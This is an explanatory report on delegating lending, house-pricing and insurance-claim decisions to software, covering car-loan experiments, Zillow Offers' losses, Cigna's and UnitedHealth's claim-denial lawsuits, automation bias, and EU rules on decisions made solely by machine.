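Only the first two rows adjust for other features of the loan. People and software performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans.

*Rise of the Machines* provides much stronger evidence than the estimates from the Dutch lender's logs, because the lender it studies randomly assigned real applications to software or underwriters and waited to see who repaid. However, Indarte (2021), in a discussion of the paper, points out that the data leave out rejected applicants. Outsiders therefore can't check that the software and the underwriters received similar applicants.

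### Underwriters paid by the contract

Jansen and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. The first is that the underwriters' interests differed from the lender's. According to Indarte, underwriters earned an average of about $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment based on how their loans performed. They therefore wanted to win the bidding. For a high-risk borrower seeking more than 125% of the car's value, the lender required an exception and a higher rate, which made the bid less attractive to the dealer.

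The underwriters' loans cluster just below that threshold. Their borrowers there had lower credit scores and more past bankruptcies than their other borrowers near the threshold, and the underwriters charged them less than the software did. Within three years, the default rate on loans just below the threshold was about 9 percentage points lower for the software than for the underwriters. Elsewhere near the threshold, the difference was about 1 percentage point.

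The other reason is that people can't weigh dozens of facts at once. Jansen and colleagues measured complexity by how inaccurate default forecasts tended to be for each kind of loan, and found that the software's advantage was larger for more complex loans. Indarte asks whether complex loans are also easier to manipulate. If they are, this finding would be more evidence of the first problem, bad incentives. The answer matters for delegation because a lender can correct bad incentives by changing how it pays underwriters, but that won't help them weigh more facts.

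The experiment had no group in which software and underwriter worked together. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested something closer to that with lenders who already relied on a machine's credit scores. A random half of them got a slider for adjusting the score. According to Jansen and colleagues' summary, this discretion slightly improved on the machine's recommendations.

### After the pandemic began, people did better

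The car-loan experiment's results all come from stable years. Khoei compares loans that Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies made before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. At both lenders, software decided some applications and people decided others, and the share decided by software jumped at certain credit scores. At Nissan, for example, it rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers just above and just below such a score are nearly alike, so a difference in their default rates probably comes from whether software or a person made the decision.

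Before the pandemic there was no significant difference in defaults, which agrees with the experiment, since these borrowers had fairly high credit scores. Afterwards, Khoei estimates, a loan approved by software was 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years. An increase is believable, but not one this large, because only 2.7% of all the loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Crossing a cutoff raised the chance of an automated decision by only about 8 points on average, so the method multiplies a small difference in defaults, and any error in it, by twelve or more.

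A more plausible estimate comes from comparing lenders that had automated everything with lenders that also employed underwriters. Three-year defaults rose by 2.6 percentage points more at the fully automated lenders, though the two groups might have fared differently for other reasons. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes and low credit scores, the group in which software had outperformed people during the stable years.

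Khoei attributes this to the models still relying on pre-pandemic repayments, while underwriters read the news. Government aid had temporarily raised many credit scores, and people in some industries were about to lose their jobs. Underwriters' loans did become smaller and shorter compared with those from software. But a lender can respond this way without having a person examine each application, because a manager who sees layoffs coming can lower the maximum loan in the software on the same day. Fully automated lenders evidently could change some settings, because they raised their interest rates by about 0.4 points more than the others did.

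The gap later narrowed, which Khoei attributes to newer data reaching the models. Lenders with underwriters had meanwhile moved only 2.6% of their loans from software to people. They had few trained staff in reserve for such an emergency.

Many lenders already divide the work by difficulty, with software deciding the clear cases and people the rest. Mills (2026), in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, describes the same pattern for AI agents in banks and insurers, based on an interview with Maik Taro Wehmeyer. Wehmeyer heads Taktile, a company that sells software for financial decisions, so he has an interest in recommending such mixed systems, and the article contains no figures on how well they work. The car-loan experiment is evidence against this division in normal times, since it gives people the complex loans, on which they did worst. Khoei's results support it during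 a shock. (In Europe, the law on decisions made solely by machine may also require a person.)

### Zillow forecasts house prices

Zillow Offers, which began in 2018, made cash offers to homeowners, renovated the houses it bought and resold them. It could afford to pay at most the expected resale price minus the costs of repairing, holding and selling the house, so Zillow had to forecast the resale price about six months ahead. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company eventually concluded this was too hard.

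In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The market was cooling by then. Fortune (2021) reported that sales of homes under $250,000 were level with the previous year in May but 23% lower in September. In October Zillow stopped buying homes and blamed a shortage of labour for renovations. Two weeks later it closed its home-buying business and announced that it would cut a quarter of its workforce. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, now said that house prices were far less predictable than the company had expected.

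Zillow wrote down about $304 million on homes it had bought for more than its own later estimates of their selling prices, according to a copy of its results at ChartExchange. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. The Real Deal's *Zillow reports 880M loss on failed home flipping business* (2022) puts the loss on the whole operation at $880 million, with an average loss of about $25,000 per home sold, before interest. Zillow Group lost less, $528 million in 2021, because its property websites made money. The homes sold faster and at smaller losses than Zillow had feared when it closed the business.

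### Software or managers?

In Barton's account, the forecasting failed. Investors who sued the company allege instead that managers raised the prices the software had set. Most of the public detail comes from their complaint, and no court has ruled on whether it is true.

A 2024 court order, attached to Zillow Group's (2026) appeal to the US Supreme Court, summarises the allegations. At first, Zillow based its offers on an algorithm and the judgement of specialised pricing analysts. In February 2021 it announced a programme in which the algorithm generated the initial offer, and the complaint alleges that no pricing expert took part in that step. The algorithm then underestimated how fast prices were rising, so Zillow missed its purchasing targets, according to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*. According to a filing published by the investors'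 law firm, KTMC (2026), managers decided the model's prices were too low and added "overlays" to them.

These overlays were part of a programme called Project Ketchup, meant to help Zillow catch up with its competitors. Purchasing managers allegedly raised the algorithm's price by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow told investors that the growth came from strong demand and better pricing models. The complaint also alleges that Zillow cut contractors' pay and that many of them then turned down work, leaving the company with unrenovated houses it couldn't sell.

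Zillow argued on appeal that it had not revealed the manual overlays until November 2021, after the period covered by the suit. The existence of the overlays therefore seems undisputed, though their size and effect remain allegations. In 2025 the appeals court decided only that the investors could sue as a group. Wolfe (2026) reports in *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action* that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 5 October 2026. Later that month Zillow agreed to settle for $212.5 million, according to Law360's *Zillow To Pay $212M To Exit Investors' Home-Flipping Suit*. The settlement still needed a judge's approval on 29 October, according to Levine (2026) in *Zillow $212.5M Investor Settlement Over Zillow Offers*. PYMNTS notes that Zillow has denied wrongdoing in the shareholder cases.

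The overlays could have been large enough to account for much of the loss. When Zillow was closing the business, it offered about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021), or about $400,000 each. The maximum overlay of 7% would be about $28,000 on a home at that price, slightly more than the average loss per home. But nobody outside the company knows the average overlay, so the forecast may still have caused much of the loss.

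If the allegations are true, Zillow Offers is a poor example of full delegation, because the company reduced the role of people who looked at individual houses and then let managers raise prices across many houses at once. Like the car lender's underwriters, these managers had a reason to want more deals.

### Errors that don't cancel out

The car lender succeeded even though it learned of its mistakes later than Zillow did. The online appendix by Jansen and colleagues shows that the risk of default peaks about 24 months after a car loan begins. Zillow hoped to resell its houses within months. The lender could wait because it had more than 15 years of past loans, and the relation between a borrower's debts and the risk of default had not changed much. Zillow needed to predict the level of house prices half a year ahead while prices were moving unusually fast, and it was buying more than three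 houses for each one it sold.

The two companies also differed in how far their errors cancelled out. Suppose a model's estimates for houses worth $400,000 typically miss by $28,000, too high for some and too low for others. Over 9,680 purchases these errors nearly cancel, leaving an average error of about $28,000 / √9,680, or $285 per house, and a total of less than $3 million. Now suppose the model also overestimates every house by 4%, because it projects that prices will keep rising. That adds $16,000 per house, or $155 million in total, and buying more houses increases the loss.

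Errors in pricing car loans can also affect many loans at once, as the pandemic showed. In ordinary years, though, one borrower's illness or job loss has little to do with another's, and a lender can cover such losses by charging every borrower a little more. A fall in house prices, by contrast, affects all the houses a company owns at the same time.

Having an employee approve each purchase would probably not have caught such an error. In the example, an employee checking one house would have to notice a $16,000 overestimate from a model that is often off by $28,000. She may also expect prices to keep rising, as everyone around her does. People at Zillow allegedly thought the model's prices were too low.

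The error is much easier to see in a group of results. With these figures, about 24 resales would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a shared error of $16,000 from random variation. KeyBanc, an outside investment firm, found a similar pattern at Zillow. On 31 October 2021, two days before the closure, it reported that Zillow had listed many of its houses for less than it had paid for them. Zillow had the same prices and could have made the comparison earlier.

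Even so, supervision of pooled results comes too late for houses the company has already bought. A limit on unsold houses would keep their number down. If Zillow had bought at most two houses for each one it sold in the third quarter of 2021, it would have bought about 6,100 instead of 9,680. Software can enforce such a limit without a forecast or an opinion on any single house, but a person has to choose the limit and be willing to miss a purchasing target of 5,000 homes a month.

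### Sellers decide which offers to accept

Because of adverse selection, a company that buys from the public can lose money even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose two houses look the same in the data and the model values both at $400,000. One is worth $420,000, and the other, which has a noisy bar next door, is worth $380,000. The owners know what their houses are worth, so if the company offers $400,000, only the owner of the worse house accepts, and the company loses $20,000. If it offers $420,000, it gets both houses but still loses an average of $20,000 per house.

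The business can work if owners will accept less in return for a quick sale. If both owners would accept 5% less than their house is worth, an offer of $399,000 for each house is enough to buy both. That is slightly less than the houses' average value, so it leaves almost nothing for costs.

The car lender faces a similar problem, since it is most likely to win the bidding for borrowers whose risk it has underestimated. But it sees defaults only on loans it has made, so a model trained on those loans already reflects the kind of borrower it tends to win. A model that estimates the value of any house, as Zillow's did, doesn't account for which owners accept the company's offers. Indarte asks whether algorithms would do worse in lending that depends more on facts outside the file, such as small-business loans, but doesn't answer the question.

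A person who looks at individual cases can be useful here. Someone who visits the house will hear the noise from the bar and can lower the offer for that house alone, but they can't learn from the visit whether the whole market will fall by 4%.

Acceptance rates also give early warning of pricing errors. When a model lags behind a rising market, its offers are too low and owners refuse them, which is consistent with the allegation that Zillow missed its purchasing targets in June 2021. When the market slows, the offers become too generous and owners accept quickly. The company can see this on the same day, months before the first resale, so a doubling of purchases in one quarter is a reason to check prices before buying more. Wehmeyer similarly advises lenders to watch how the shares of approvals and refusals change over time.

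### Opendoor buys faster again

Opendoor, formerly a competitor of Zillow Offers, is still in the business and is automating more of it. It uses AI to speed up underwriting, standardise inspection data and improve its valuations, according to Inman's *Opendoor Pushes AI Pivot Amid Stock Volatility* (2026). These uses contribute to the price, but they don't show who makes the final decision on an offer.

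Opendoor's purchases rose from 1,169 homes in the third quarter of 2025 to 1,706 in the fourth, and in February 2026 its chief executive, Kaz Nejatian, said it had bought 537 in the previous week, as Real Estate News (2026) reported. That month, RISMedia's *Opendoor Positive on Achieving Goals Despite Mixed Earnings Report* (2026) quoted him as saying that one would expect such rapid expansion to bring "sloppy underwriting", but the company had seen the opposite. Opendoor's own release, *Q4 2025 Open House* (2026), credits more accurate pricing and "disciplined selection".

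On its February results call, Opendoor said October 2025 was the first full month of purchases under its new approach with enough resales to judge, according to Statementdog's transcript. It had therefore been buying homes this way for about four months before it could assess even the first purchases, and by then it was buying much faster.

Opendoor's results for the first quarter of 2026 looked better. Online Marketplaces' *Opendoor Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the margin on homes after direct costs rose from 1.0% to 4.4% and the share of homes on the market for more than 120 days fell from 33% to 10%. The company signed more than 5,000 contracts to buy homes, twice as many as in the previous quarter, but still made a net loss of $173 million, of which $120 million was pay in shares.

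Rapid buying alone makes some of these figures look better. A home bought in February can't have been on the market for 120 days by the end of March, so each newly bought home Opendoor lists lowers the share that have been on the market that long, even if Opendoor overpaid for it. The margin covers only homes already sold, most of which Opendoor probably bought before the surge. According to the investors' filing, Zillow also announced positive results per home for two quarters in a row before it found that it had overpaid for the houses it still owned.

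## Insurance doctors approve denials proposed by software

No law required Zillow to have a person check each price, but many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The doctor, called a medical director, works for the insurer. Software may propose the denial, but a person has to approve it, so on paper the insurer has not delegated the decision. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had approved more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022. According to company documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

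### How PxDx works

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), uses a list of the illnesses for which Cigna considers each test or treatment appropriate. Software checks the procedure and diagnosis on a claim against this list. Cigna can pay automatically if they match; otherwise the claim goes to a medical director as a proposed denial. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed these denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

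None of this requires machine learning. Cigna says PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm", as Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Checking codes against a list is an algorithm by most definitions, but a very simple one, and whoever wrote the list made the important choices. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the list a nerve test that it had been paying for without review. Officials estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added the test. This was a policy decision, and the medical directors only signed the resulting denials.

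The same estimates help explain why doctors had to sign the denials quickly. The denials saved Cigna about $135 each, while former executives said that an ordinary denial, which a nurse and a medical director both examine, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $200 each, 17,800 ordinary reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, more than Cigna saved by not paying for the test.

Cigna disputes much of this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says that directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they agree to a denial. It adds that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and that most patients pay nothing extra. Only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, according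 to a company statement quoted by Hilton in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

### What a doctor can check in the time

The average is in dispute, but ProPublica also saw a spreadsheet with the number of PxDx cases each doctor handled. Former Cigna doctors said these cases were all denials. One medical director handled 121,000 in the first two months of 2022. That period has about 40 working days, so a doctor who worked eight hours a day and did nothing else would have had 9.5 seconds for each case, enough to read about 38 words at a typical speed of four words a second.

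| Basis | Time per denial | Words a doctor could read |
|---|---|---|
| Former doctor's account of a batch of 50 | 0.2 seconds | 1 |
| Average in company documents | 1.2 seconds | 5 |
| Upper limit for the doctor with 121,000 denials | 9.5 seconds | 38 |

Even the upper limit gives an insurance doctor only enough time to confirm that two codes don't match, which the software has already established. Finding out why the patient's own doctor ordered the test would take longer. At five minutes per claim, reviewing the 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or full-time work for nearly 80 doctors.

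More time might not have been enough either. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a lack of vitamin D, and Cigna refused to pay for it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he probably could not have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed his record and found the test justified. In this case, the reviewer's independence seems to have mattered more than having a second review.

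### Automation bias

Reviewers who do have the evidence in front of them may still accept the software's proposal when the evidence contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main part of the experiment, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

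People don't always defer to machines. In some of the experiments on AI advice, people who had made up their minds before seeing the advice often kept their own wrong answer when the AI was right. It may therefore help to have reviewers judge a claim before they learn what the software proposes. This is difficult with PxDx, because a claim reaches the medical director only if the software has found a mismatch, so the doctor knows the proposal before reading the claim.

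### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A similar dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool developed by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. UnitedHealth uses it for members of its Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within Medicare, the federal insurance for older people) who need care in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. The families of two deceased members sued in 2023, alleging that the tool overrode physicians' decisions, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

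The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson told Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, that the tool is a guide that helps inform families and caregivers about the care a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan.

Whether software is only a guide depends partly on what happens to employees who don't follow it. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how it evaluates and pays the staff who recommend care after a hospital stay, and on whether it designed the tool to replace physicians' judgement. UnitedHealth doesn't have to produce the source code. The order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital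 care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the allegation, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes in those years.

### The lawsuits are about who decided

Neither lawsuit depends mainly on whether the denials were medically wrong. Under Cigna's plans, a medical director decides what is medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because doctors approved the denials. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that a plan with this requirement clearly doesn't allow an algorithm to decide while the director merely "pushes the button". The judge had to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, including the 1.2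 seconds, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

The case has since narrowed. The judge found that claims from three of the six plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx, and a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that a fourth plaintiff left in August 2026. Only one of the remaining two still has a claim under California law. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, the parties proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to ask to represent everyone affected. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

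In the UnitedHealth case, the surviving claims concern the promise in members' coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs argue that members paid too much for insurance because they did not get this review. On this theory, a member could claim damages even if every denial was medically correct. In August 2026 the plaintiffs were opposing UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a defence against the theory (*Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The Minnesota court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent all affected members, and a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027.

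### Few patients appeal

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth reversed more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed (Zachary, 2026, *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*). Social media posts presented this as a 90% error rate for the AI, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026). But patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of appeals that succeed can be far higher than the share of all denials that are wrong.

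Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If 50 out of 1,000 patients appeal and 45 of them win, at least 45 of the denials were wrong, but the appeals don't show how many of the other 950 were. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 4.5% to 99.5%.

Low appeal rates also weaken the insurer's incentive to be careful. Wrongly denying a $350 claim saves the insurer $350 unless the patient appeals. If 5% of patients appeal, the insurer saves at least $332 per wrong denial on average, before the cost of handling appeals. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who was not involved in developing PxDx, told ProPublica that from a cost perspective it makes sense to deny everything and see what comes back.

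An insurer could estimate its error rate by having independent doctors fully review a random sample of denials. A sample of 400 would give an estimate accurate to within about 5 percentage points. At a few hundred dollars per review, this would cost perhaps $100,000.

### Laws that require a clinician

California already had a rule against denials by software when Cigna was using PxDx. Section 1367.01(e) of its Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors approved or denied the claims.

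California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further by barring software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician who decides must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement. Signing 50 denials unread would clearly break either law. Neither law covers every patient, because federal law largely displaces state rules for employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves. It also largely displaces them for Medicare Advantage, which is why the Minnesota court dismissed several of the claims against UnitedHealth.

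A rule about what doctors must consider is harder to enforce than one about who signs. An insurer can show the file on the screen and record that the doctor opened it, but the doctor may still accept every proposal. The share of proposals that doctors reject is not a reliable test, because a very low share could mean either that nobody is checking or that the software is nearly always right. A regulator could instead add denials that it knows to be wrong to the queue. A doctor who catches 80% of bad denials would stop about 40 out of 50 planted ones, while a doctor who signs everything would stop none. (European law, which restricts decisions made solely by machine, also has to distinguish real involvement from a signature.)

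### Medicare's own experiment

The federal government has begun to use AI in a similar review. Its WISeR pilot (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) started in six states on 1 January 2026. Patients in traditional Medicare rarely needed advance permission before, but now need it for certain procedures that are often of little benefit, such as some steroid injections. Private companies use AI to help review the requests, and a clinician must review every denial, as Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

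The companies earn money when a request does not lead to a paid claim. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but this discourages wrong denials only to the extent that patients appeal. If a company earned $100 for each wrong denial and 5% of those patients appealed successfully, it would still keep an average of $95 per wrong denial.

Use of the targeted services fell quickly. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett of the first six months of the pilot. Relative to other states, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, while untargeted services did not change significantly. *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) also presents the results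 as a drop in use. These percentages don't separate unnecessary procedures from necessary ones, or denials from requests that doctors never made because of the paperwork. They therefore can't show whether the clinicians reviewing the denials exercise any judgement.

Other evidence suggests that the reviews went badly at first. Between January and March, Medicare's administrators wrote to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and reports of patient harm, based on about 1,000 pages that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained by suing the government. The foundation is a digital rights group that criticises the programme. Federal officials maintain that such reviews can reduce fraud and contain costs, according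 to *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026).

### Approvals that need no reviewer

Insurers have a good case for automating the payment of routine claims. Cigna says it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and a claim with the right codes can go through without anyone looking at it. Making a doctor confirm these payments would delay them and raise costs without protecting the patient. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, also argues that everyone gains when insurers refuse unneeded care cheaply. This argument for removing the doctor is weaker because it holds only if the list identifies unneeded care correctly.

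The laws in California and Arizona and the rules of WISeR all let software approve coverage but require a clinician to make any denial. This seems sensible because a wrong denial can leave a patient with a large bill or without care, and the patient may never challenge it. A wrong approval costs the payer some money, but an auditor can find it later in a sample of paid claims.

Approvals can be wrong too, so they still need supervision, especially when the insurer is spending someone else's money. In October 2026, Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren and four other employers sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it had improperly approved claims under health plans that the employers fund themselves (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). An insurer that automates approvals takes on the same risk, whether or not software approved the claims in this case.

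The division also leaves a gap, because software or a contractor can do harm by delaying a request without denying it. A rule that covers only denials doesn't require a clinician to look at a request stuck in a backlog. California's law covers delays as well. For WISeR, a deadline after which a request counts as approved would close the gap, and slow reviews would then hurt the contractor instead of the patient.

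## European courts and lawmakers on decisions taken solely by machine

The US laws on health claims cover one kind of decision in one industry, but the European Union has a general rule. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions about people that software makes alone. The rule covers simple checklists as well as machine learning, so it would apply to a system like Cigna's PxDx unless the doctors' signatures counted as human involvement. The hardest question about Article 22 is when such involvement counts. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, dealt with part of that question in a 2023 case about credit scores.

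### A ban with three exceptions

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) lists three conditions for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. Automated processing includes profiling, in which software uses personal data to assess or predict things like someone's reliability or finances.

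The CJEU treats Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains, although it is worded as a right. A company may let software decide alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person contest the decision, give their own view and have a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

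Article 22 therefore permits software to decide alone in some cases, with a person available to intervene on request. This is a weaker check than supervision, because nobody has to monitor the results. If only 5% of people asked, the share Cigna expected to appeal, the software's decision would be final in 95% of cases.

The contract exception applies only if the automated decision is necessary for the contract. Under guidelines the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, it isn't necessary if the company has another effective method that intrudes less on people's privacy. A firm that receives tens of thousands of job applications may be able to show that it can't sift them without software, but a bank whose officers could read each loan application has a weaker case.

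### Who refused the loan?

The 2023 case began with a woman in Germany whom the judgment calls OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some that she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and she went to court.

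If SCHUFA was right, the lender was the only decision maker, so SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, even though it could have. The lender couldn't explain the score because SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU saw this as a gap in legal protection. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

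The judges reached this conclusion by reading "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation that can significantly affect someone. SCHUFA's scoring clearly counted as profiling by software. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", which was enough to show a significant effect.

SCHUFA then needed one of the three exceptions. A credit agency usually has no contract with the people it scores, so the German court considered whether a national law on scoring authorised the practice. It seriously doubted this because that law regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left the question to the German court.

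### Adding a person at the end

A company can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee confirm whatever the software proposes. Under the 2018 guidelines, human involvement counts only if the employee considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic.

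The SCHUFA ruling creates a further problem for such companies because it applies to the score, not the final decision. Suppose a bank's officers refuse 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. They may be following the scores, or reading each file and reaching the same conclusion. The CJEU set no percentage at which reliance on a score counts as strong, and gave no method for telling these two situations apart.

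The bank could test how much its officers rely on the score by hiding it in a random sample of files. If officers who can't see it refuse only 70% of these applicants instead of 97%, the score changes the result for about a quarter of them, which suggests strong reliance. If they still refuse 97%, they are reaching the same result without it.

The ruling's implications for a bank with its own scoring model are less clear. The gap that worried the judges doesn't arise there, because the bank holds all the information and is responsible for the final decision. But their broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on two companies being involved. If an officer nearly always follows the model, the bank would be taking a risk by assuming that the officer's involvement puts its refusals outside Article 22.

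### What the company has to explain

The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good, the opposite of the result the operator had acted on.

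An expert for the Vienna court thought that CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula and the value she had scored on each factor. To let her check the calculation, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had produced by the same method over the surrounding year. The CJEU instead held that people have a right to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. But a company can't use its model's complexity as a reason to refuse an explanation.

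The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. Chae and colleagues tested this kind of explanation, called counterfactual, on loan decisions. CK might learn, for example, that she would have got the contract with €200 more in monthly income. She only needed to know how the agency had used her data, so that she could contest the result, whereas an analyst who wants to improve a process needs to know what would make people more likely to pay.

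Credit agencies often object that their models are trade secrets. The CJEU held that an agency raising this objection must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the ruling prevents courts from applying it that way.

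A company owes this explanation when software decides alone, so a lender that has an employee genuinely review each decision may owe applicants less information than one that doesn't. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly corrects this. For most uses the Act classes as high-risk, people can ask for a clear explanation of the software's role in a decision that seriously harms their interests, even if an employee made the decision.

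### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 lists high-risk uses of AI, several of which are common business processes, including assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, deciding on public benefits, selecting job applicants, and deciding on promotions and dismissals. Fraud detection is exempt from the credit category. A listed system can also be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares a human assessment, provided it doesn't profile anyone. Software that only applies rules people wrote doesn't count as AI under the Act, so the Act probably doesn't cover PxDx.

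Article 14 mainly requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Developers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as banks or employers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. They must also monitor the system and, before using it on employees, tell those employees and their representatives.

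Neither article requires a person to approve each loan refusal or dismissal. Supervision can be enough, depending on the risk and on how independently the system acts. The Act requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it. A bank could therefore meet the Act's requirements by having trained staff supervise automated refusals, but it would still need to qualify for one of Article 22's exceptions.

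The duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. Lawmakers separated the AI Act amendments from a larger reform package because they had to act before the original deadline, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, gave the amendments final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

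### Looser rules in Brussels and London

The larger package, the Digital Omnibus, also contains a new version of Article 22. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objects that the European Commission wants to move away from the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, makes a similar criticism.

The Commission's wording allows automated decisions "only where" one of the three exceptions applies, which is logically the same as forbidding them unless one applies. The change to the contract exception matters more because it would let software decide alone even if a person could have made the decision. Employing loan officers would then no longer, by itself, weaken a bank's case for relying on that exception.

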